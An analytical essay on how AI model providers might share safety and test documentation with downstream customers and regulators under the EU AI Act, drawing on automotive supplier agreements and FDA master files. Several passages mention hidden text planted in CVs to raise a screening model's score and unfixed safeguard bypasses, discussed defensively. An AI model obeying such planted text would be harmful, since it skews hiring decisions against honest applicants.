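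Read literally, this means that a model supplier cannot use Article 25(5) to refuse information its customer needs to comply. But under Recital 88 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* page), suppliers should give this help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets". The most likely explanation is a numbering mistake. Yet legislators amended paragraphs 2 and 4 in July 2026 and left paragraph 5 unchanged, so a system provider could argue that the omission is deliberate.

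A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot override it. A court would probably give suppliers some protection anyway, because general trade secret law applies whether or not Article 25 repeats it. The puzzle may also matter less than it seems, because a secret can be shared without losing its legal protection. A supplier that gives a bank its test results under an enforceable confidentiality agreement keeps its trade secret, but would lose it by posting the results online. Both readings of Article 25 therefore allow confidential disclosure to the customer, and neither requires publication.

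The Act does not specify who decides whether something is a secret when the two sides disagree. The CJEU answered that question for a different law in a case about credit scoring. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited a trade secret and refused to tell her more.

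In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU held that EU data protection law entitled a woman to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. She did not need the full algorithm, and a complex formula alone would not have been an adequate explanation. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be suitable. Similarly, a bank mostly needs to know how a model behaves, and much less how its developer built it.

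If a company believes that the required information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access*, the procedure is likely to raise questions about when and how companies should consult the authority, and to create extra work for authorities.

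Margoni and King want the same approach for the AI Act. A provider would have to show that a specific piece of information meets the legal definition and that secrecy is necessary. The AI Office or a national authority would then give a reasoned decision, which the provider could challenge in court. They propose making basic information public, sharing confidential information with the authorities, and keeping a public register of anonymised decisions to discourage excessive claims of secrecy.

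Their argument is stronger for the public than for a bank. It mostly concerns the public summary of training content, which copyright holders and others need to enforce their rights, and the Austrian customer was likewise exercising a personal right. A court might give less weight to a bank's commercial and regulatory need for a list of failure modes. Margoni and King have a closer precedent in public procurement. In *Antea Polska*, a 2022 case, the CJEU held that a public body must make a bidder justify a claim of secrecy, and that even when the secret is genuine, the body must disclose the gist in neutral form as far as possible. Margoni and King acknowledge that their proposal would also depend on authorities having enough staff.

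The ruling could cause another problem for a bank, because the bank cannot give an authority disputed information that it never received from the model provider. A rejected job applicant might have the same right as the Austrian customer, depending partly on how much of the decision the recruiter really makes.

The Data Act offers a more detailed model for disputes between companies. Under its recital 31, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, a company cannot normally refuse a request for data just because the data is a trade secret. It may refuse only in exceptional circumstances, case by case, if it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage despite the recipient's safeguards. According to the law firm Freshfields, the company must also justify its refusal in writing and notify the national authority, and the user can complain.

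A bank cannot use these rules to obtain model documentation, because they cover only data from connected products and related services. Unlike these rules, Article 53 sets no threshold for refusing information and requires no written reasons or notice to an authority. A system provider can complain to the AI Office under Article 89, but it may struggle to show that a refusal was unjustified without seeing what the model provider withheld.

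The Data Act's rule may become weaker. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a draft that would let companies refuse to disclose a trade secret if serious damage is "likely", even without exceptional circumstances. They could also refuse if there is a high risk that entities from outside the EU would obtain or use the secret unlawfully. The Czech government objected, in comments to the Council of the EU, that the text under discussion would make the exemptions widely applicable. A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) would keep refusal as a last resort. The dispute will probably continue, since Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that Parliament is not expected to settle its negotiating position before early 2027.

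### Imitation and misuse

Model providers can reply that the legal definition understates what they would lose. Publication is permanent and makes the information available to every competitor, including those against whom an EU court cannot easily enforce a ruling. Under the Data Act, a company that shares data can demand remedies from a recipient that obtained the data by deception and used it to build a competing product, but a provider that publishes its methods has no such claim against the people who read them.

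The evidence on imitation is mixed. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, and Mozilla's own calculation gives 4.4 months. With a lead that short, even a little help to competitors could hurt the leaders. But competitors have stayed this close without access to the leaders' confidential documentation, so keeping it secret cannot be holding them back very much. The figures do not show how much faster they would catch up if the leaders published more. The worry is mainly about training methods and data mixtures, and a table of error rates by age group seems unlikely to help a competitor build a better model.

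The argument about misuse is stronger for a narrower set of facts, such as unfixed weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Wan and colleagues note that several companies have said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before releasing a model. If a model is safe enough to release only because of its safeguards, publishing a way around them creates danger well beyond the hiring tool that uses the same model. The index seems to reflect this limit on what should be published. Companies earn credit for having a process through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and for disclosing major security incidents, but no indicator requires them to publish weaknesses they have not yet fixed.

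Security is a poor reason to disclose nothing, though. Eight of the 13 companies publish some account of how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other items. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security. This evidence shows what companies are willing to publish but not how often attackers use it, which would be more helpful to know.

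The level of detail therefore matters most. A provider could warn publicly that hidden text in a CV can raise an applicant's score, and advise customers to remove such text before screening, without publishing the sentences that work. Every bank and recruitment agency could act on that warning. But a bank that wanted to check whether its filter catches the known attacks would need the sentences themselves, or someone who has them to run the test.

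## The case for telling the customer under contract, as car makers and suppliers do

Under a contract, the model provider could give those attack sentences to the bank's security staff without putting them online. On this view, the firm responsible for the finished product should have the safety information about its parts, and a contract should bar it from sharing that information. Article 25(4) of the AI Act gives some support to this view, since it requires the supplier and the system provider to agree in writing on what the system provider will receive.

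The main argument for telling the customer is that each firm has only some of the relevant facts. Schnurr points out that the system provider knows the application and how its components interact, while the supplier knows about coming updates and emerging risks. Suppose a model provider knows that its model often misreads dates in tables, and the bank knows that many of its applicants use a CV template with a table of past jobs. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they mean that the tool will miscount many applicants' experience. The model provider could not work this out, because it has never seen the template.

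Car makers have long dealt with the same problem. They buy airbags, brakes and much of their electronics from other companies, but they are responsible for the whole vehicle.

### Who does which safety task

ISO 26262 is the international standard for protecting people from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Its eighth part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers safety work that a car maker shares with its suppliers. The firms comply jointly and record in a development interface agreement who is responsible for what, from the first concept to the scrapping of the car.

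Take an electronic brake controller. Before choosing a supplier, the car maker evaluates whether it can do such work, for example from its quality management and earlier safety assessments. The car maker typically works out what could happen if the brakes failed and sets the required safety level, on a scale from A to D where D is the strictest. The two firms then divide up the rest. A German-language summary by the research organisation Fraunhofer lists what their agreement should contain:

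- the safety manager on each side
- how they will adapt the standard's safety process to the project
- the activities each firm carries out, and the people or departments responsible
- the documents and other information they will exchange
- the safety targets
- the supporting processes and tools, including how the firms coordinate

Fraunhofer also outlines an example for a hardware component rated C, in a table with one row per activity and separate columns for what the customer sends the supplier and what the supplier sends back.

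The standard does not prescribe how to split the work, and many interface agreements are little more than a table of documents and their authors. Even a bare table would improve on Annex XII, which lists topics without assigning responsibility for testing. A bank reading the annex cannot tell whether the model provider has tested for bias by nationality or expects the bank to do so.

### Parts designed without a known car

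Some suppliers don't know which car their product will end up in. For example, the designers of building blocks for driver-assistance chips don't fully know at delivery how they will be used, according to Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication. The industry calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Its designers assume a context, build the part to be safe in it, and write down their assumptions.

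The supplier gives the car maker a safety manual, which describes how the part can fail, what protection it contains and what the rest of the vehicle must provide (the "assumptions of use"). For instance, a chip supplier might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. The car maker has to check that its design includes such a circuit. If it doesn't, the car maker can add one, show that something else covers the risk, or ask for a different chip. If it does none of these, the supplier's safety case no longer holds for that car.

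ISO exempts off-the-shelf parts developed in this way from its rules on interface agreements, but the assumptions still need to be validated in the actual vehicle. ISO's examples of such parts include operating systems and software libraries. A foundation model is much more like these than like a brake controller, because the model provider builds one product for many customers whose applications it doesn't know.

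A safety manual also protects secrets fairly well. It describes how the part behaves and what the part needs, and leaves out most of the design. But it contains only the assumptions the designers noticed they were making.

### A summary to keep and a full report to inspect

A newer standard, ISO/SAE 21434, requires a matching agreement for cybersecurity. The German car industry association, VDA, published a template for it, *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021). For each document, the template sets out who is responsible, who approves, who supports the work, who only needs to know about it, and how it is exchanged.

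For chapters 5 to 9 of the standard, 17 of the 23 documents are marked "short as deliverable and full at location". Presumably the customer gets a summary to keep and can read the full version where the supplier holds it. The 17 include the supplier's security audit report and its cybersecurity case, the argument that the product is secure enough. The summary of that case must cover the evidence that the supplier met the customer's requirements and the reason the remaining risk is acceptable. The interface agreement is the only document the supplier hands over in full.

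A bank could keep a two-page summary of a model's test results and known attacks, and one of its engineers could read the full report in a secure online viewing room that blocks copying. The engineer would still learn things the bank can use, such as which kinds of hidden text to filter out. Inspections take time on both sides, but car makers reduce the burden by sharing the results of suppliers' security audits through a scheme called TISAX.

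### How much of a recipe a supplier may hide

The car industry also has a rule for secret information that customers would like to see in full. Since 2000, suppliers have reported what their parts are made of through the International Material Data System (IMDS). Car makers need this information partly because EU law restricts lead, mercury, cadmium and hexavalent chromium in vehicles. For example, a company that makes plastic pellets lists the substances in the plastic on a data sheet and sends it to the firm that moulds the dashboard. That firm includes the information in its own data sheet and sends that to the car maker, which can reject it.

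The recipe for a plastic can be a valuable trade secret, so the supplier may hide substances that account for up to 10% of a material's weight. It can mark them as confidential or enter a generic label such as "further additives". But it may not hide any substance on the industry's list of declarable and prohibited substances, even within the 10%. Car makers, parts suppliers and chemical companies maintain the list.

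Model documentation cannot be measured as a percentage by weight, but a list of facts that no supplier may hide would be very useful. It would settle the main disputes over secrecy in advance, instead of leaving the first decision to the model provider. A list for models used in hiring could include the results of any test for different treatment by sex, age or ethnic origin, and any known condition that makes the model misread a CV.

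Such a list would be harder to write and enforce than the one for chemicals. A laboratory can check a dashboard for lead, but nobody can list a failure mode that hasn't been found yet. The list could also discourage testing, because a model provider that must disclose every bias result may prefer not to run the test. To counter this, the list would have to require certain tests, or at least a plain statement that the provider has not done them.

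### Rules that travel with the data

Catena-X is a data network that German car makers, suppliers and software companies launched in 2021. Each firm keeps its own data instead of putting it in a central database, and offers it to others through software called a connector. Every offer comes with a machine-readable usage policy. A policy might, for example, allow the recipient to use the data only to trace faulty parts. The two firms' connectors settle on the policy before any data moves.

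A model provider could attach similar rules to its documentation, so that a bank may use a test report only for the CV tool's compliance file and only while the tool is in service. The software mostly cannot control what an employee does with a report after it arrives, so from then on the provider depends on the contract. The record of who received which version, and on what terms, may be of more practical benefit than the restrictions. A provider with thousands of customers would need such a record, and so would a bank that later has to prove what the provider told it.

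### When the supplier lies

The Takata airbag scandal is the main warning against relying on contracts. Takata, a Japanese company that was one of the world's largest airbag makers, used ammonium nitrate in its inflators. After years of heat and humidity, ammonium nitrate can deteriorate and then burn too fast, bursting the inflator's metal housing and throwing fragments at the people in the car. More than 25 people have died this way in the United States alone, where the recalls cover about 67 million inflators.

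According to the US Department of Justice, Takata began giving car makers false test reports around 2000 to hide that some inflators did not meet their specifications. Executives continued to withhold the true results after inflators started to burst on the road. The company pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017.

Unlike a bank, the car makers had agreed specifications, regular test reports, a long relationship with the supplier and engineers who could run their own tests, yet the fraud still lasted about 15 years. Testing new inflators on delivery would not have helped much, because the danger grew with age. Some car makers may also have known more than this account suggests. Lawyers for injured drivers argued in a Florida court that several had known about the hazard for years.

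The Takata case was not a failure of ISO 26262, which first appeared in 2011 and covers electronics, not propellant. But an interface agreement has the same weakness, because the customer mostly reads what the supplier chooses to write. The right to sue was also of little value to the car makers. Takata agreed to pay them $850 million, a fraction of what the recalls cost, and filed for bankruptcy a few months later. Ten car makers hired the rocket company Orbital ATK to investigate independently why the inflators burst.

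The risk that a model provider will mislead a bank depends on the type of information. The bank can rerun an accuracy test on a few hundred CVs, so it would probably catch a provider that inflated its figures. It has no similar way to check a statement about how the provider screened its training data for bias. A right to inspect full reports would help a little, since falsifying a whole set of records takes more effort than falsifying a summary.

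### An interface agreement for the CV-screening tool

A short annex to the contract between the bank and the model provider could combine the car industry's tools. The deadlines in the draft below are illustrative.

| Subject | The model provider | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Confirms that hiring is a permitted use | Describes the tool, the jobs and the applicants' languages |
| Bias | Shares its test results by sex, age and origin, or states that it has none | Tests the finished tool on its own CVs |
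| Performance | Supplies a summary of test results and of conditions that worsen them, and opens the full reports to inspection | Checks whether those conditions occur in its CVs, and measures the tool's accuracy |
| Attacks | Describes the known types, and shows working examples to two named security staff | Builds filters and tests them |
| Logs | States what it records and for how long, and retrieves records when the bank suspects a risk | Keeps its own logs and identifies the requests concerned |
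| Incidents | Warns the bank within five working days of a relevant failure at any customer | Reports failures it finds, without applicants' names |
| Changes | Sends a change notice before replacing the model | Repeats its tests |
| Secrecy | Gives a written reason for each item it withholds, and offers a substitute | Limits access to named staff, and uses the information only for this tool |

The annex would also name a contact on each side and oblige the bank to share information, because the model provider can only warn other customers about a failure if somebody reports it. Schnurr likewise wants incident information to flow up the chain as well as down. He also recommends that such agreements specify what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide something the customer needs, and the last row is a mild version of that provision.

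The assumptions of use would go in a separate list, with a check for each:

| The model provider assumes that | The bank checks by |
|---|---|
| CVs are in a language that the provider has tested | Counting the languages in last year's applications |
| The bank's software removes hidden text before the model reads a CV | Sending CVs with planted hidden text |
| The model extracts facts from CVs and does not score applicants | Reviewing the instructions that the software sends to the model |
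| A recruiter looks at rejected applicants as well as the shortlist | Sampling past decisions |

The third assumption matters because a bank that combined extraction and scoring in one request would be using the model outside the conditions the provider assumed. Even good test results from the provider would then be weak evidence of how well the tool works. If the assumption were not written down, both firms might miss the problem.

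### Direct or through the chain

The draft assumes that the bank has a contract with the model provider. A bank that rents the model through a cloud host may not have one, so Schnurr would have information passed along the chain of existing contracts. The alternative is a bilateral flow, in which every supplier informs the bank directly.

Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the system provider and its suppliers, which seems to favour bilateral flows. But Recital 88 refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", and Schnurr thinks this may support a chain, since the bank directly incorporates only what it gets from the host. He also argues that a chain needs fewer agreements and adjusts quickly when a supplier changes. The car industry's practice mostly fits his view. Suppliers pass IMDS data sheets up the chain from one to the next, and ISO applies its rules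 at every level, including to subcontractors' subcontractors.

Passing secrets along the chain of contracts could expose them to competitors, a drawback Schnurr does not discuss. A model provider might have to send its test results to the bank through a host such as Amazon or Microsoft, which also builds its own models. Each step can also delay a warning and lose some of its detail. It would probably be better for the legal duty to follow the chain of contracts and for the model provider to send the most sensitive documents straight to the bank under a short confidentiality agreement.

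Unrequested warnings also raise a practical problem. The supplier has to stay in contact with every system provider concerned, and a model provider may not know that someone is using a hosted model to screen CVs. The bank could solve this by registering its tool with the model provider, which takes almost no effort.

### What a customer may ask for

A customer's right to ask must have limits. A model provider with thousands of customers could not answer even a tenth of the 488 questions in the Intesa Sanpaolo toolkit for each of them. Schnurr warns that a large number of speculative requests would delay the legitimate ones.

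He reads two limits into Article 25(4). The information must be necessary for a specific duty that the system provider has under the Act, and a request must not demand more than the state of the art supports. At a minimum, the supplier must provide any information that is relevant to compliance and that the customer cannot reasonably find out itself. By this test, the bank may ask whether the model provider found that its model marks down career breaks, since this is relevant to risk management and the provider may have tested far more cases than the bank can. The bank cannot demand the full rules for filtering the training data, because it doesn't need them for any duty. A request for the exact test questions is harder to judge. The bank could write its own, but it would then struggle to tell whether the provider's good result applies to its applicants.

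Schnurr also suggests that a customer should be able to ask for more information when the input has more influence on the system's risks. If the model only extracts dates and degrees, the bank can compare its output with the CVs and needs fairly little from the provider. If the model also scores the applicants, the bank has a stronger claim to know how it behaves. Schnurr admits that this influence may be hard to measure and asks for official guidance.

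In his scheme, a supplier could avoid these duties by clearly ruling out high-risk use, for example in its terms of service. The exclusion would not protect a supplier in a contract for the high-risk system if it knew about and accepted that use, or marketed its model for it. Allowing such exclusions is reasonable for the supplier of a small web service who doesn't know the service is part of a hiring tool. But if the major model providers all excluded high-risk use, banks would have few models to build on.

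### Whether official contract terms exist

Under the wording reproduced by myctrl.tools, any voluntary model terms that the AI Office recommends for these contracts must be free of charge and take account of the needs of specific sectors. In June 2026 Schnurr still described such terms as a possibility, and the AI Office does not appear to have issued any by early December.

The July amendment added "AI model" to Article 25(4) but, in the text on the Council of the EU's site, did not change the separate sentence on model contract terms, which still refers only to tools, services, components and processes. This shouldn't prevent the AI Office from writing terms for AI models, since a model is presumably a component.

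Related guidance is further along. The European Commission planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In November 2026 it opened a consultation on a template that certain deployers will use to assess effects on fundamental rights, announced in its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It has already published complete model contracts for the Data Act. Its *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* (October 2026) has a separate set of terms for each relationship in which the Act requires data sharing, plus one for voluntary sharing. The AI Office could copy this structure, with one set of terms for a bank and a model provider and another for a bank and a cloud host.

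Until then, firms can borrow from two other templates. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* (2025) are for public bodies that buy AI, and include a full version for high-risk systems. They mainly govern the sale of a finished system to its user, one step further down the chain. The working document carries a disclaimer that it is not an official position. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, objects that such clauses carry the Act's shortcomings into public contracts. Terms for model providers would do the same if they simply repeated Annex XII. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), which a group of technology lawyers drafted privately, come closer to the bank's needs because they include a clause on third-party suppliers to system providers.

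### How well the comparison with cars holds

A car maker chooses its main suppliers years before production starts and often works with them for the life of a vehicle. It can visit the factory, and its engineers know the supplier's engineers. A large model provider has a very large number of business customers, most of whom accept its terms online. Even much smaller software companies work this way. The company Unless, for example, has a standard appendix, *EU AI Act compliance*, in which it assigns the roles under the Act to itself and its customers. A negotiated interface agreement is therefore realistic for a large bank, or for a customer that commissions a specially adapted model, but not for a recruitment agency with ten staff, which has no bargaining power.

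The safety manual works much better than individual agreements for large numbers of customers. A model provider could write one manual for each model version, with a chapter for each common high-risk use, and give it to every registered customer under the same confidentiality terms. The small agency would get the same chapter on hiring as the bank. Individual agreements would then only need to cover what is specific to one customer, such as access to logs.

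Confidentiality also gets harder to maintain as the number of customers grows. If 2,000 firms each let five employees read the manual, 10,000 people will know what is in it, and the provider will have great difficulty tracing a leak. That risk is acceptable for error rates by age group, which there is little reason to keep secret anyway. Working attacks would have to stay out of the manual, and the provider would share them only with the few customers who can show that they need them and can keep them secure.

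The comparison is weakest on the kind of failure involved. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions and expressly excludes a system's normal performance. A brake controller that ignores a signal is malfunctioning, but a model that underrates foreign degrees may be working as its developer built it. The car industry needed a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that cause danger without any fault, such as a camera that can't recognise a pedestrian in poor light. Writing a safety manual for a model is closer to dealing with that second kind of danger. A chip's designers can list most of the ways it might break, but a model provider can describe only the weaknesses its tests have found so far, and the bank will keep receiving CVs on which the model hasn't been tested.

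## The case for telling only the regulator, as drug master files do

If 2,000 firms can read a model provider's safety manual, it can leak from any of them. The provider could avoid most of that risk by giving its secrets only to a regulator. The regulator would read them when a customer applied to sell a product built on the model, and would not share them with the customer. Suppliers to American drug companies have worked this way for decades. They submit a confidential master file to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and their customers refer to it when they apply for approval.

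A regulator has some advantages over a customer. It sells no competing product, and it can read one file on behalf of every firm that uses the model. Because it also sees those firms' applications, it may notice a pattern that no single customer could. Lying to a regulator is also riskier, since FDA can inspect a supplier's premises and knowingly giving a US federal agency false information is a crime in itself. Takata's customers, by contrast, relied heavily on the test reports it sent them.

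### From filing to use

Suppose a chemical company makes the active ingredient of a blood-pressure pill and sells it to five drug companies. Each drug company must show the FDA that its pill is safe, effective and of consistent quality. Part of the evidence concerns how the ingredient is made, which is the chemical company's main trade secret.

A chemical company can describe its process to FDA in a drug master file. FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989), a guideline for suppliers, sets out the procedure. Filing is voluntary, and a file can cover a factory, an ingredient, packaging, an additive such as a colouring, or other information that FDA agrees to accept. FDA staff check that each file meets minimum requirements for format and content, and give it a number. The numbers have passed 30,000, though many of the files are no longer active.

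The supplier then writes a letter of authorization, which lets FDA consult the file for a named customer. The letter specifies the customer's products and the sections or pages that FDA may use, and it commits the supplier to following what it wrote in the file. The supplier sends the letter to FDA and a copy to the drug company, which puts the copy in its own application and can then rely on the file without having read it.

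FDA reviews a drug master file's technical contents only when an application refers to them. Even then the file "is never approved or disapproved", in the guideline's words, because the reviewer is deciding on the drug product. The same file could be good enough for one product but not for another, since an ingredient that is pure enough for a skin cream may not be pure enough for an injection. Suppliers of ingredients for generic drugs have paid a fee since 2012, and FDA does an earlier check of whether their files are complete before it reviews them for an application.

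If the reviewer finds a problem in the file, FDA writes to the supplier with the details and tells the drug company only the general subject. The company might learn, for example, that the file needs more information on impurities, but not which impurity worries the reviewer. When the supplier sends FDA the missing information, it should also send the drug company a copy of the covering letter, so that the company knows about the reply.

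The wording of the letter of authorization can affect whether FDA approves a drug. In the presentation *Letters of Authorization*, FDA supervisor Johnson (2026) describes a hypothetical ingredient maker with two factories, one of which FDA has never inspected. A drug company buys only from the inspected factory, but the letter isn't limited to that factory. FDA assumes that a customer uses everything in the file, so it declines to approve the drug because of the uninspected factory, even though the drug company buys nothing from it. The solution is a new letter that covers only the inspected factory.

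A model provider would face the same problem if it kept one file for several versions of a model. Each customer's letter would have to name the version and how it is hosted, or a weakness in an old version could delay a product that runs on the new one. Johnson also stresses that every authorized party needs its own letter and that FDA can't open the file without one. A provider with thousands of customers would therefore need thousands of letters, although software could write most of them.

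Master files can also refer to other master files, which would help when a cloud company hosts the model. A host such as Amazon could file information about how it runs the model and refer to the developer's file for the rest, with a letter of authorization for each reference. FDA could then follow the references from the finished product back to the developer. The developer's secrets would never pass through the host, which avoids the main drawback of sending them along the chain of contracts.

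After filing, the supplier must keep a list of everyone who may refer to the file, report once a year on what has changed, and notify customers of relevant changes. FDA can close a file if the supplier stops sending the annual update. A model provider would need to update its file far more often than once a year.

### Europe's file has two parts

The customer cannot see any part of an American drug master file. FDA's guideline does not divide the file into an open part and a closed part, although some accounts describe it that way. A supplier can still give its customers a private summary, and a large drug company can often insist on one.

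European regulators use a divided file, the active substance master file. The supplier sends the applicant's part to both the regulator and the drug company, which includes it in its application. This part outlines the manufacturing process and gives the ingredient's specification, impurities and stability. The restricted part, which the supplier sends only to the regulator, contains the details of the process, such as the conditions for each step and the evidence that the process works reliably.

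Annex I of the EU's medicines directive, Directive 2001/83/EC, limits what the supplier can keep in the restricted part. It requires the supplier to give the drug company all the data the company may need to take responsibility for the medicine. For instance, the company needs to know about an impurity that could end up in its pills, because it has to decide which tests to run on each delivery. It can usually do without the exact temperature of the reaction that produced the impurity.

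| | US drug master file | European active substance master file |
|---|---|---|
| What it can cover | Ingredients, packaging, additives, factories and some other information | Active ingredients only |
| What the customer sees | Nothing, unless the supplier chooses to share it | The applicant's part |
| Who learns the details of a problem | The supplier | The supplier, and also the customer if the problem is in the applicant's part |
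| Whether the regulator approves the file itself | No | No |

The European version seems better suited to AI because it makes the supplier and the regulator consider what the customer needs to know, whereas the American version leaves that to private negotiation. But neither part of the European file will cover a danger that the supplier hasn't recognised, as drug companies learned in 2018 when cancer-causing nitrosamines were found in blood-pressure medicines.

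### Master files for medical devices

FDA has a separate master file system for medical devices, and it now wants to use that system for foundation models. A company that makes a heart monitor may buy the plastic, the battery and the sterilisation service from others. FDA's guidance page for suppliers, *Device Master Files*, explains that reviewers need information about these purchases, which the suppliers may be willing to show to FDA but not to the monitor's maker. A master file also lets a supplier describe a material or process once when many devices use it.

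The page lists no specific requirements for a file's contents, but FDA turns away files that lack substance or contain nothing a company could reasonably regard as confidential. Accepted subjects include materials, components, manufacturing methods and the results of laboratory or clinical studies. Software isn't on the list, but the categories are broad.

Three of the rules would matter a good deal to a model provider.

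- **Withdrawal.** A supplier can't withdraw its authorization once FDA has consulted the file and approved the customer's device. A model provider that fell out with a customer could therefore not undermine the approval afterwards, although nothing in this rule would make it keep the model running.
- **Incomplete files.** If the file is incomplete or inaccurate, the customer's application may suffer. The supplier loses a sale at most, so the pressure to fix the file comes mainly from the customer, who can't read it.
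- **Public access.** Anyone can request FDA records under the Freedom of Information Act. FDA withholds trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it asks suppliers to mark what they consider secret, but material that is already public gets no protection.

The rule on public access also limits how much a provider can keep secret in a master file. For devices that need its most demanding form of approval, FDA must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision. The disclosure rules apply equally to information that the applicant included by referring to someone else's file. If a model's error rates for older patients were an important part of the evidence, the provider might have trouble keeping them private. That would be good for hospitals, but a model provider should know about it before filing.

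### FDA's proposal for foundation models

On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. One of its 26 questions is about a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer of a foundation model, or a platform that hosts it, would submit confidential information to FDA. A company seeking approval for a device built on the model could then refer to the file with the holder's permission.

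Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the fullest list of what the file could contain:

- the model's architecture
- where the training data came from
- the uses that the developer supports
- known limitations and failure modes
- results on health care benchmarks, and performance for different groups of patients
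- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates
- whether audit logs are available

The list includes failure modes and test results, which the EU's Model Documentation Form leaves out. FDA also seems to want material that developers already produce in some form. According to another law firm's briefing, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), developers could submit the information through model cards, for example.

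The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that the finished product is safe and effective for its intended users. The discussion paper says FDA would evaluate the device as its maker intends to deploy it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review.

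As with drug master files, the regulator would not approve the foundation model itself. A model that is safe enough to rewrite a discharge letter in plain language may be dangerous when it recommends insulin doses. Approving the model would encourage companies to treat every device built on it as safe, and would give the provider a marketing claim that the evidence could hardly support.

FDA's idea is older than the discussion paper makes it look. Innolitics reports that when it first consulted FDA about a device built on a foundation model, in 2024, FDA suggested a master file for the model in its minutes. The law firm Covington proposed master files for AI in drug development in 2025. The same logic applies there, because a drug company may want to rely on another firm's model without being able to see inside it.

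### What a reviewer could do with the file

A hypothetical firm has built a chat tool that tells people with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department. FDA would place this tool near the top of its proposed risk scale because a wrong answer could kill someone. The tool performs very well when the firm tests it on a public set of medical cases.

A high test score may mean little if the model's training data included the test cases. Innolitics notes that the discussion paper lists this problem, known as contamination, among the weaknesses of public benchmarks. The firm can't rule it out because it doesn't know what data the model was trained on, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index showed that the leading providers don't adequately report such overlaps. With a master file, the reviewer could compare the firm's test with the provider's account of its data, if that account was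 detailed enough. If they overlapped, FDA could ask for a test on new cases. This is probably the best single argument for a regulator channel, because only someone who sees both sides' documents can find the overlap.

The reviewer could also use the file to decide which tests to request. Suppose the model provider has found that its model underrates symptoms that patients describe in Spanish, and the firm has tested its tool only in English. The reviewer could ask for tests in Spanish. The firm would then find the weakness without seeing the file.

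But in that case the secrecy achieves very little. The request for Spanish tests reveals most of the finding, and the firm could have started the tests months earlier if the provider had told it. Other firms that use the same model for purposes outside FDA's remit, such as booking appointments, would learn nothing. A closed file is useful for information that the reviewer needs and the customer doesn't, but the customer needs to know how the model performs in Spanish.

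The European split would deal with this better. The table below is a rough sketch of how it would divide FDA's proposed contents. It follows the rule in the medicines directive that the customer gets whatever it needs to take responsibility for its product.

| Subject | Applicant's part, for the device maker | Restricted part, for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Type of model and approximate size | Full design |
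| Training data | Languages, subjects and period covered | Named private sources, and the share of each |
| Limitations and failure modes | Everything that could affect the device | Working attacks that the provider hasn't yet fixed |
| Health benchmarks | Scores, and a description of each test | Private test questions, and checks for overlap with the training data |
| Performance by patient group | Scores for each group | Methods for reducing the differences |
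| Guardrails | What they block, and how often they fail | How they work |
| Updates | Notice periods and support dates | Unannounced plans for the model |
| Audit logs | What the provider records, and for how long | Security details of the logging system |

Most of what a device maker needs fits in the applicant's part. The restricted part would hold information that is valuable to competitors or dangerous in the wrong hands, which is much less than FDA's full list. This suggests that disclosure to the regulator works best as an addition to disclosure to the customer. A provider that put everything in a file only the regulator could read would be withholding a lot of information that there is little reason to keep secret.

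Sharing the dangerous material carries some risk even with a regulator, because an agency that held attacks that still work on every major model would be an attractive target for hackers. The agency could reduce this risk by reading the material on the provider's premises, much as customers in the car industry can inspect some full reports at the supplier's site.

### How firm the proposal is

So far the file is only an idea. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the official page for the discussion paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. It also leaves open whether the paper's approaches fall within FDA's existing legal powers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies this as an unanswered question.

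There is probably less doubt about the master file than about the paper's other proposals. FDA already has the programme, filing would be voluntary, and the agency doesn't currently prescribe what a device master file must contain. It could most likely accept one from a model provider now. Requiring providers to file would be more doubtful, since the model provider isn't the company applying for approval.

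Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could take several months or years. It notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later. In the meantime, policy developed through individual decisions. In 2020, FDA accepted the first plans that let a company make agreed changes to an AI device without a new application, several years before Congress explicitly authorized it to do so. Foundation model files could begin the same way, with one provider, one device maker and a willing reviewer.

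Few products are available to test this approach. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Innolitics disagrees, or at least counts differently. It cites UpDoc, a tool FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. Either way, FDA has hardly any experience reviewing the kind of device for which a foundation model file would matter most.

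### The comments

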